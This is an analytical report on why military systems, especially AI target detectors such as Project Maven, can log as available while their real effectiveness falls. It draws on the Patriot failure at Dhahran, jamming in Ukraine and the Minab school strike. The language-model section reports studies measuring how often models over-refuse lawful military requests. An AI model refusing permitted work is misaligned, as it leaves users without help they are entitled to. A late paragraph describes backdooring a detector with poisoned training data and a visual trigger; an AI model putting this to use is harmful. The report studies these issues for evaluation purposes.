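Many systems also have states between working and broken. The model can include them if engineers estimate the probability of each state and the capability in it. Suppose the detector's processor sometimes overheats and then analyses only some of the frames, which lowers recall to 0.50. At the start of a mission, the detector is fully working with probability 0.85, reduced with probability 0.10 and down with probability 0.05. If it starts fully working, it has a 90% chance of staying that way, a 6% chance of dropping to the reduced state and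 a 4% chance of failing. If it starts in the reduced state, it has a 90% chance of staying there and a 10% chance of failing. For simplicity, the calculation uses the capability of the detector's final state for the whole mission.

| State | Probability at start | Probability at end | Capability | Contribution to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.85 | 0.650 |
| Reduced | 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
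| Down | 0.05 | 0.094 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to an effectiveness of about 0.72. This version gives a partly working detector partial credit, while the monthly availability count treats it as fully available. But the states still describe the equipment, so a detector over snow is in the "full" state because nothing in it has broken.

The committee's approach was one of several. The US Army Materiel Command's *Maintainability Engineering Theory and Practice* (1976) covers it alongside concepts from the US Navy and from ARINC, an engineering company. In *A System Effectiveness Model for Ship Weapon Systems*, McClune, a Royal Navy captain, proposed the formula SE = P.A.U for system effectiveness, where P is designed performance, A is availability and U is the probability that the crew uses the system properly. U depends on factors such as training, morale, doctrine and the enemy.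 In the example with the overloaded analyst, U would be 30/44, or 0.68, while P and A would stay the same. McClune warned that the formula's simplicity should not lead anyone to expect "a printout of victory probability".

### Where the model breaks down

The model's estimate is correct only if C is up to date. The committee recognised this and wanted engineers to repeat the estimate throughout a system's life and periodically check its capability in service. But A and D come from maintenance logs, whereas updating C requires someone to find out what the system missed, so it is tempting to update only A and D and keep the C from the acceptance test.

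The calculated effectiveness would then change only with the equipment's reliability and upkeep. Suppose better maintenance raises the detector's availability from 0.95 to 0.97 while the unit is flying over snow. With the old C of 0.85, E appears to rise from 0.73 to 0.74, but with the true C of 0.65, E is 0.57.

For conventional equipment, it is often reasonable to assume that C is constant. McClune notes that much planned maintenance is done to keep equipment performing as specified, and that crews can check a radar against standard targets. If the radar has weakened, a technician can replace the worn part and restore it. A learned model's recall changes when the unit moves or the enemy repaints its trucks, and there is no worn part to replace. Engineers can retrain the model, but retraining may change its recall in every condition, so they need to measure C again.

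One could extend the model by treating each type of terrain as a separate state. If the unit spends a third of its time over snow and the rest over semi-desert, the average C is about 0.78 and E is about 0.67. This works if someone has listed the conditions in advance and measured recall in each. It doesn't account for unlisted conditions, which are where a learned model is most likely to fail unexpectedly. The average also matches neither terrain, since E is 0.73 over semi-desert and 0.56 over snow.

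The definition of availability also assumes that a mission is called for at a random time. But an enemy who learns that the detector performs poorly in snow can wait for snow before moving. The average over all weather would then overstate how well the unit performs when it is needed.

Recall is also an imperfect choice for C. The committee defined capability by the results of the mission, but false alarms don't affect recall. A detector that drew a box around every rock and shadow could have a C of 1 and still overwhelm its analysts with false alarms. If C were 0.58, the measure of effectiveness from the overloaded unit, E over semi-desert would be about 0.50 instead of 0.73.

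Some effects do not fit into the formula. The Weapon System Effectiveness Industry Advisory Committee left out psychological effects such as deterrence, which it thought were a matter for military judgement. It pointed out that well-hidden wooden missiles might deter an enemy but would be useless in a war.

Even when the inputs are accurate, E alone doesn't show which factor is low, because it is a single product. With D at 0.90, a detector with an availability of 0.95 and a recall of 0.65 has an E of 0.56, and so does one with an availability of 0.73 and a recall of 0.85. Better maintenance or more spare parts would help the second detector but do little for the first.

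The two detectors would also affect the unit differently. Analysts know when a detector is down and can watch the video themselves, but if its recall has fallen, they may go on relying on it because they have no sign that it is missing more vehicles than before. The formula counts a vehicle missed during a known outage the same as one missed by a detector they believe is working.

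## What the authorised mission is and who sets it

The authorised mission is the combination of tasks, conditions, users and level of performance for which officials approved a system. If the vehicle detector performs poorly over snow, whether that counts as a failure depends on what they approved it to do. For a learned model, the approval must also specify the software version, because a retrained model may behave differently.

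"Authorised mission" does not appear to be a defined term in American defence rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09, comes closest to the idea but does not use the term. It refers to a weapon's "intended mission sets" and repeats a departmental principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testing should cover those uses throughout a system's life. The rules on readiness refer to assigned or identified missions. No single approval covers every part of the mission, so anyone who wants to know a system's authorised mission has to piece it together from documents that different offices issue for different purposes.

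| Part | Example for the vehicle detector | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find vehicles in drone video and alert an analyst | Requirement; for a weapon, also the legal and senior reviews |
| Operating conditions | Semi-desert, by day | Requirement and test report |
| Users and training | Analysts who have passed a two-week course | Training plan and test report |
| Software version | Version 1, with a fixed confidence threshold | Test report, authority to operate and model card |
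| Required performance | Recall of at least 0.80 and precision of at least 0.75 | Requirement |

The threshold belongs with the version because an operator who lowers it changes recall and precision without touching the model.

Required performance is often the hardest part to set. *Measuring Reliability*, a discussion card for British defence AI teams that supplements the official rules in JSP 936, suggests that an AI system should be at least as reliable as the people or established method it replaces. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the 18th Airborne Corps' 2024 evaluations, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. By the British standard, Maven was not good enough to replace the analysts, though it could still have helped them with video they had no time to watch. No public figure since then shows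 whether the gap has narrowed.

### Which approval settles what

A system can need many separate approvals. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems. He issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo targets delays in four areas: authority to operate, radio frequencies, weapons safety and legal review (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). These approvals do not establish how many drones a system stops.

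The requirement sets the task and the minimum performance, and the test report records how well the system did, with which users and in which conditions. The two may not match. For example, a requirement might call for detection "in all weather" when testers had only semi-desert to fly over. If an official then approves fielding without adding a limit, the system is authorised for use over snow, where nobody has tested it. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing therefore recommends that testers help make requirements testable and that test results inform the concept of employment, which describes how units will use the system.

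An authority to operate is a security official's permission to run a system on a military network. Kane and Chaudhry explain that the process determines whether the software would create a cybersecurity risk for its host network. Reviewers check, for example, how users log in, which connections the software opens and whether it has known vulnerabilities.

If an engineer replaced the weights in the vehicle detector's model with random numbers, the software would still open the same connections and use the same logins, so a security reviewer could reach the same findings. The detector's recall, however, would be close to zero. Security can affect performance, since an intruder could tamper with the model or cut off its video, but protecting a model from tampering does not show how good it was to begin with.

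A security approval may not apply to the software in use. Approval can take 12 to 18 months, while suppliers update their most capable models every few months. Kane and Chaudhry write that the version under review is often obsolete before it is approved. They want provisional security approvals to become the default for such models, but they also want a separate evaluation of whether the model does its task, which no deadline could override. They think the Pentagon cannot currently staff that evaluation. On 1 May 2026 it nevertheless increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

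A model card is a developer's summary of a model, including its intended uses, training data, test scores and known weaknesses. It may be the only document that sets out most parts of the authorised mission together, but it does not give anyone permission to use the model. After fielding, it is most useful for identifying the version that testers examined. In September 2026, the Pentagon began to require a similar record for AI that helps to write software. Teams must log the models and versions they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That rule does not cover models like the vehicle detector.

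### Extra reviews for weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers check that the weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Their conclusion depends on how others describe the weapon's use and performance. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians raises a legal problem, but a lawful weapon can still miss most of its targets.

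Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exception applies. The main exception covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

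The rules tie the senior review more closely to a mission than any other approval. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. Commanders must also use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. The directive defines failure more broadly than the Navy's reliability rules do. Its definition includes any degradation of intended function and lists unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes, so missed targets in snow would count as failures.

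However, the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a vehicle detector on an unarmed drone. If the drone is armed and the detector points out possible targets for an operator to choose from, the directive applies but does not require a senior review. It does require one if the drone can fire at whatever the detector finds.

It is unclear how often officials have carried out the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional report stating that no weapon was known to have gone through it. That evidence is old, and a review could take place without a public record. People also disagree about which weapons need a review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The rules may soon change, since the White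 House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a public announcement of a new version.

### Four hard cases

A system can be available, effective and authorised in almost any combination. In each of these cases, the vehicle detector is available 95% of the time.

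| Case | Effective? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts use it to find boats, and it does so well | Yes for boats, but nobody requires that mission | No |
| The unit uses it to find vehicles over snow | No, with a recall of 0.65 | No, if the approval is limited to semi-desert |
| The supplier replaces the approved model | Unknown until someone tests the new one | No, unless the approval covers updates |
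| A commander starts to use its reports for strikes | Not shown for the new mission | No |

Suppose analysts notice that the detector draws boxes around boats on a river, and their own count suggests that it finds nine in ten. Strictly, this is not part of operational effectiveness, which concerns the missions a unit is required to carry out. The count is also weak evidence if the analysts made it on a few clear days. But an outright ban would waste a helpful discovery. One possible compromise is a conditional or time-limited approval, which the counter-drone memo allows when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The unit could use the detector to look for boats for a month while testers measure its recall on the river.

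Over snow, the detector is doing its approved task in conditions that nobody approved. If its recall there had been 0.85 instead of 0.65, the unit would have been effective but still unauthorised, because authorisation depends on what officials accepted beforehand rather than on results. If the approval instead permits "detecting vehicles in drone video" and sets no limit on terrain, the unit may fly over snow, even though the detector falls short of its required performance there. If the detector were part of an autonomous weapon, someone would have to decide whether snow differs "substantially" from semi-desert. The drop in recall from 0.85 to 0.65 suggests that it does, but nobody can know the size of the drop until someone measures recall over snow.

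An update can improve a model's average performance but make it worse for the mission. Suppose a patrol needs to find only trucks, and 50 trucks and 50 cars pass under the camera. The approved model finds 45 trucks and 40 cars, for an overall recall of 0.85. The supplier's new model finds 39 trucks and 49 cars, which raises overall recall to 0.88 but lowers recall for trucks from 0.90 to 0.78. The availability log records only a short restart, so the drop can't be detected from it.

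Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the US government, summarises the June 2026 memorandum as requiring a guarantee that no supplier can modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. Under that rule, an unannounced update would be unauthorised even if it improved the model. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also calls for adopting leading suppliers' new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for tests. Keeping the old version indefinitely would leave its known faults in place. Officials could instead approve a procedure in advance, such as allowing any update that meets separate minimum scores for trucks and cars on a test set the supplier has never seen.

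The September memo bars the services from repeating a counter-drone system's safety review for the same configuration and use unless a significant change has introduced a new danger. This is according to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A new model changes the configuration, so the earlier review would not automatically cover it.

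In the last case, the mission changes but the system does not. The unit has been using the detector to decide where to send a patrol, and a commander now orders the unit to pass vehicle positions to strike aircraft. Five of every 22 reports are false alarms. Each used to take up two minutes of an analyst's time, but now one that a hurried analyst misses could lead to an attack on the wrong object. The detector still meets the standard for road alerts, but that is no longer the unit's mission. The commander may change the mission, but doing so does not show that the detector is good enough for the new one.

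Changes in doctrine can have the same effect across a whole force. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisages systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If practice changed in that way, software that now only recommends targets could become part of an autonomous weapon, and need a senior review, without any change to its code.

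### Language models

An analyst can mark each box an object detector draws as right or wrong. But the same language model might summarise a report, draft an order and answer a question about first aid, and each task needs its own standard. The Department of Defense guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to future editions, so it gives officials little help in setting these standards.

The government and its suppliers have also disagreed about who decides which tasks are permitted. Kane and Chaudhry report that Anthropic wanted to be able to limit the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Removing a limit from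 a contract does not change the model, which may still refuse a request because of how the supplier trained it.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic requests that they thought a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put them to 31 public models and sorted the replies into answers, refusals, vague deflections, admissions of ignorance and blanks. DeepSeek R1 answered the most requests, at 66.7%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most, at 98.2%.

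*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. The few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may engage or how to treat detainees.

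The difference is large even for the same model. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' requests and none of the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. The veterans picked requests that were likely to be refused, while Johns and colleagues screened their questions to avoid violence and asked only for a choice between options. Neither figure is therefore the refusal rate a headquarters would see in ordinary work. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models and could benefit from evidence that general-purpose ones refuse too much. Suppliers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

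The meaning of an overall refusal rate depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a headquarters makes 1,000 requests a day, of which 950 are routine and 50 resemble the veterans' requests. If the model answers every routine request and refuses 94.7% of the others, it refuses about 47 requests, or 4.7% of the total. It would meet an overall limit of 5% while being almost useless for the 50 requests closest to combat. Officials would therefore need to set a limit for each type of task.

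They would also need to set a limit in the other direction, because a model that never refuses would score perfectly on lawful requests but would also help with unlawful ones. Johns and colleagues recommend training models to tell the two apart and sending doubtful cases to a human. An availability log would still record a model that refuses too much as available, because the service is running and returns a reply. Blank replies are harder to interpret. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the veterans' requests, and FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that a separate safety filter blocked the output. If so, the software worked as its supplier intended, but a user could easily mistake the blank reply for a crash.

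## Systems that stayed available while their performance fell

The vehicle detector over snow is an invented example, but several real systems have behaved like it. Some did a task well enough in one set of conditions and then did it badly, while the equipment kept working. Others were never good enough for the task, and units discovered this only by using them. An availability log looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Engineers can try to restore a system that got worse to its earlier performance, but if a system was never good enough, someone has to decide whether to keep developing it or drop it.

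Armed forces rarely publish availability logs for individual systems, so what a log would have shown must be inferred from the rules for counting a system as available and from how the equipment behaved.

### Project Maven outside the desert

The Pentagon memo that launched Project Maven in 2017 gave it the narrow task of applying machine learning and computer vision to drone video. The project began in places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan because American drones were already filming there. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a minimum accuracy for the models, if it set one.

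An availability report would have shown nothing unusual when the models were moved elsewhere, because they still processed each frame and marked whatever they classified as an object, whether the background was sand or jungle.

According to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models struggled again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told The Wire China that they could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks that had lost their turrets, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

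In Ukraine, American staff found the problem by using the models. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a targeting cell that US European Command set up with help from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its staff collected more satellite images and asked Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms. Many of the new examples came from a long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and The Economist reports that the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. Scores then began to recover. The delay still matters because an army most needs a working detector in the opening days of a war.

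By May 2022 the corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine. On its busiest day it passed 267, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. That count does not measure how many of Maven's detections were correct.

Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Its precision at that rate depends on how many targets are present. If a square kilometre contains 40 vehicles and the model finds them all, 40 of its 50 detections are correct, and precision is 0.80. If it contains only one vehicle, at most 1 detection in 11 is correct, and precision is at most about 0.09. A search of 100 square kilometres would leave analysts with about 1,000 false detections to reject.

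The evidence that performance fell is good, but the evidence for how far it fell is weak. Most of it comes from Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), which draws on more than 200 interviews. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, and that readers may wonder whether Manson sometimes received a curated view. But people who built Maven had little reason to invent its failures, and engineers would expect such failures from models trained mainly on desert scenes. The percentages are harder to use because a "success rate" could mean recall, precision or accuracy, and neither The Economist nor The Wire China gives the number of images behind it. The team also had no human baseline, so it struggled to tell whether a given score was better or worse than an analyst's.

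In the 18th Airborne Corps' 2024 evaluations, Maven scored 60% and human analysts scored 84%. Maven's score does not show a decline from the 70% reported in Afghanistan, because the images and perhaps the scoring were different. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, states that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments. No newer test data was public in August 2026, when Kane and Chaudhry wrote that nobody could say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

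### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire. The Patriot's software had no learned model, but the failure is the best documented case of a weapon that kept running as it lost the ability to do its job.

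Engineers originally designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the Army used the Patriot to defend fixed sites against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5, and some crews left their batteries running for days.

Alpha Battery, at the air base, had run continuously for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its availability over that period was 100%.

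GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how the failure developed. When the radar detected an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the software predicted where it should appear next. The radar then processed signals only from the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed that it was a Scud and kept tracking it.

The prediction depended on the target's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part. Its registers had only 24 bits, so the conversion lost some precision. The loss grew in proportion to the count, so the longer the battery ran, the further the range gate moved from the target's true position.

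| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more, which happened after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery therefore could not have tracked a Scud during its last 80 hours of operation, about four-fifths of the time that would have been logged as available.

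The same flaw was almost harmless in the original mission, because the shift depends on both the target's speed and how long the battery has been running. After three hours, the shift for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour is only about 7 metres.

A restart set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the battery effective by limiting the shift to about 55 metres, but it would also have lowered availability slightly, because the battery would have been down for about 0.3% of the time.

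The American project office received evidence of the fault from Israel on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, but Israeli commanders had attached portable ones to their batteries, and the data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided against portable recorders because they feared that one might shut a battery down unexpectedly. Their decision to protect uptime left them without measurements that could have revealed the fault in their own batteries.

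Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli data to calculate how long a battery could safely run, although the calculation is simple, since a gate that shifts by 20% in 8 hours will shift by 50% in 20 hours. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not specify how many hours, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

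This evidence is strong because GAO's auditors examined the program's instructions, checked the key calculations and took part in a simulation, and Army officials generally agreed with the facts. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* had earlier reported the Army investigators' conclusion that a "computer failure" had paralysed the system, although the computer had never stopped. The findings do not show that a freshly restarted battery would have destroyed the Scud, since a battery that tracks a missile may still miss it.

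### Jamming in Ukraine

An operator steers a small radio-controlled attack drone towards a target by watching its camera feed. Before launch the motors turn, the battery is charged and the feed is clear, so the crew would record the drone as ready. If an enemy jammer then cuts the radio link, the drone misses even though nothing in it has broken.

Operators notice this kind of loss quickly, because the picture disappears or the drone stops responding. Drones in Ukraine now often trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator, so that jammers cannot reach the signal. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that nobody she had spoken to had foreseen this. The use of cables is good indirect evidence that jamming had seriously reduced the value of radio-controlled drones, since soldiers would be unlikely to tie a drone to a cable without a strong reason, but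 it does not show how far the hit rate fell.

Jamming can be harder to notice with satellite-guided munitions. The United States gave Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers, which can fire missiles that steer by GPS. If a jammer near the target blocks the satellite signals, a missile may miss. The launcher's crew sees a normal launch and learns of the miss only if a drone or some other source observes the impact. The launcher counts as available whether its missiles hit or not. Neither Kraus nor Manson's interviews give hit rates for jammed missiles, so they support the claim that jamming can cause misses but not an estimate of how many.

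AI guidance is one proposed answer to jamming, because it would let a drone recognise its target and finish the attack after losing its link. The publicly known American results are poor. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones the Pentagon was developing for a possible war in the Pacific. Maven's models, trained on many images of Chinese ships, could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But the algorithms arrived late, engineers had trouble fitting them to different makes of drone, and some manufacturers preferred their own. On drone boats, even a little spray on the lens could make the model lose track of a ship.

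These drones were never good enough, since nobody has reported that they once performed better. Evidence from manufacturers in Ukraine does not show how well AI guidance works there either. Every Ukrainian company that spoke to Military Times in 2026 said that it always leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, and one said it does so to protect civilians. A company could hold this policy whether its guidance was good or bad.

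### Friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Their task was to protect troops from incoming missiles without shooting down friendly aircraft. An availability report would have shown the batteries as working, because they could track a target, launch a missile and hit the target.

In 2003 a Patriot system classified the Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. At Dhahran, a battery had made the opposite error and missed a real threat.

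The deaths of the aircrew exposed the problem. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force inquiry attributed the loss of the Tornado to a combination of causes, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the autonomous operation of the batteries and the Tornado's failure to broadcast an identification signal. Kane and Chaudhry add that the batteries' largely automatic mode had conditioned operators to trust the output. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions stopped holding.

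The outline of these events is reliable because it comes from official inquiries. The inquiries do not give a rate of false classifications, and there were so many causes that it is hard to say how much each one contributed. It is also unclear whether performance had fallen at all. The Patriot's rules for classifying targets may have had the same weakness for years before a war brought enough friendly aircraft near the batteries to expose it.

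A simpler accident in Afghanistan in 2001 also depended on what operators knew about their equipment. Manson told Hendrix that American troops were calling in a strike when the battery of their targeting device ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. An availability log would have recorded a short outage and then marked the device as "up", which is when the danger began. This is a brief retelling of an old case, but it clearly shows that a device can regain power without recovering the data it held before.

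### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the city of Minab. Amnesty International put the toll at 156 people, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported the deaths of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

American staff used the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and help them choose targets. The dispute is partly about whether Maven was also supposed to check that intelligence. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, quotes Palantir, Maven's developer, as saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was responsible for data quality.

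Nothing in the reporting suggests that the software was not working. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, so an availability report would probably have looked excellent.

The failure came from an outdated record. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, and the main targeting database continued to list the site as military. This is a form of drift, because the input stayed the same while the correct answer changed.

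Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The reasons emerged over the following months, mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

Those officials give different accounts of the warnings. CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged intelligence that needed a fresh check, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Bloomberg's sources said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence.

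Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one system while other staff relied on Maven, but they imply different remedies. If CNN's sources are right, a warning worked and commanders overrode it, so they might have overridden a second one too. If staff relied on a check that Maven did not perform, adding one could help. One of Bloomberg's sources said Palantir has since built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Some targeting experts would also like software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

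Several news organisations concluded that the intelligence was years out of date, so the evidence for this is fairly strong. Other details are less consistent. The New York Times reported that officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, yet commercial images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Bloomberg's later investigation gives more weight to over-reliance on AI, but accounts of it do not describe a model misidentifying the building.

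Speed probably made the old record more dangerous. Aydogan reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards. Fifty reviewers each working 12 hours a day would have 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, but about 7 minutes for each of 5,000. An artillery targeter told Manson that he had found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as Maven's suggestions appeared.

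Reporting on the war in Gaza describes even shorter checks. According to Kane and Chaudhry, +972 Magazine found that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision about the people Israel's Lavender system flagged as suspected militants. It also found that the system flagged about 37,000 people and that officers put its error rate at 10%. At that rate, about 3,700 of those people would have been wrongly flagged. The Israeli military disputes aspects of the report.

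### Systems that were never good enough

Maven itself started this way. Its founders wanted AI in use by the end of 2017, and they sent their first models to Somalia to find objects in drone video for special operations troops. They chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The troops found the software useless and disconnected it. An availability count might not have revealed this, because unused equipment can still count as available if it would work when switched on.

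The models were poor from the start. They labelled some clouds as flying school buses, according to The Economist. Even after the troops began to find some use for the software, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

The boxes on the screen also flickered, because the software assessed each frame of video separately and might find an object in one frame but not in the next. If video runs at 30 frames a second and a model has a recall of 0.70 on single frames, a vehicle in plain view has no box in about 9 frames every second. The model almost certainly finds the vehicle at least once, but the display is so distracting that an analyst may prefer to turn it off.

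Users noticed the early failures almost at once, which is typical when a system starts badly, because they had never come to depend on it. Maven then improved. The project sent someone who understood drone video to work beside the analysts and adjust the display. During one live raid, a model spotted a person in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. In a separate test on recorded video, it detected a shepherd in under a second, whereas an analyst watching the original feed had taken 40 seconds. These successes are single anecdotes, while the early failures appear in several accounts, all of which draw on Manson's reporting.

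The clearest example of narrow training data is an Air Force experiment with a program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports how Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the experiment. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the story that December. The program was not fielded, so it had no authorised mission or availability record, but it ran and produced answers throughout the test.

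The program performed well under perfect conditions, when engineers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When they then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time, Simpson said, while its confidence was about 90%.

Testers could discover the gap because they knew what was in the images. Simpson blamed the choice of training data rather than the algorithm.

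The figure is weak evidence. It comes from one official's remarks, without the number of images or a definition of accuracy. The viewing angle and the number of missiles both changed, so the result does not show which of them lowered the accuracy. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with data from a second sensor and does not mention use in the field.

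Language models can also stay available while performing poorly. An Army air assault brigade tried AI in all its staff sections, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space and so are not good at developing courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander. A log would record the service as available as long as it returned a plan, even a poor one. Bell's staff could judge the plans because they knew how to write their own. This is one commander's judgement of the models his brigade used, and newer models may do better.

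### Sorting the causes

Performance can also decline so gradually that no single day stands out. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the study of Air Force testing, gives the examples of dirt building up on a sensor and landscapes slowly changing in satellite images. It also warns that an update to a sensor's software can alter the data a model receives. The maintenance log might then record a successful update on the same day that the model's recall began to fall.

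An enemy can cause a sudden loss of performance by planting a backdoor. The attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the model works normally until it sees a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a particular paint marking on a truck. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so the model could pass its tests and run without a fault until the enemy used the marking.

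The people who respond to a poor availability figure could have fixed few of these problems. The crew at Dhahran only had to restart the battery, but no one had told them how often. Maven's engineers needed new images and time to retrain the models. Drone units needed another way to control their drones, and the target list for Minab was missing a note that was in a different database.

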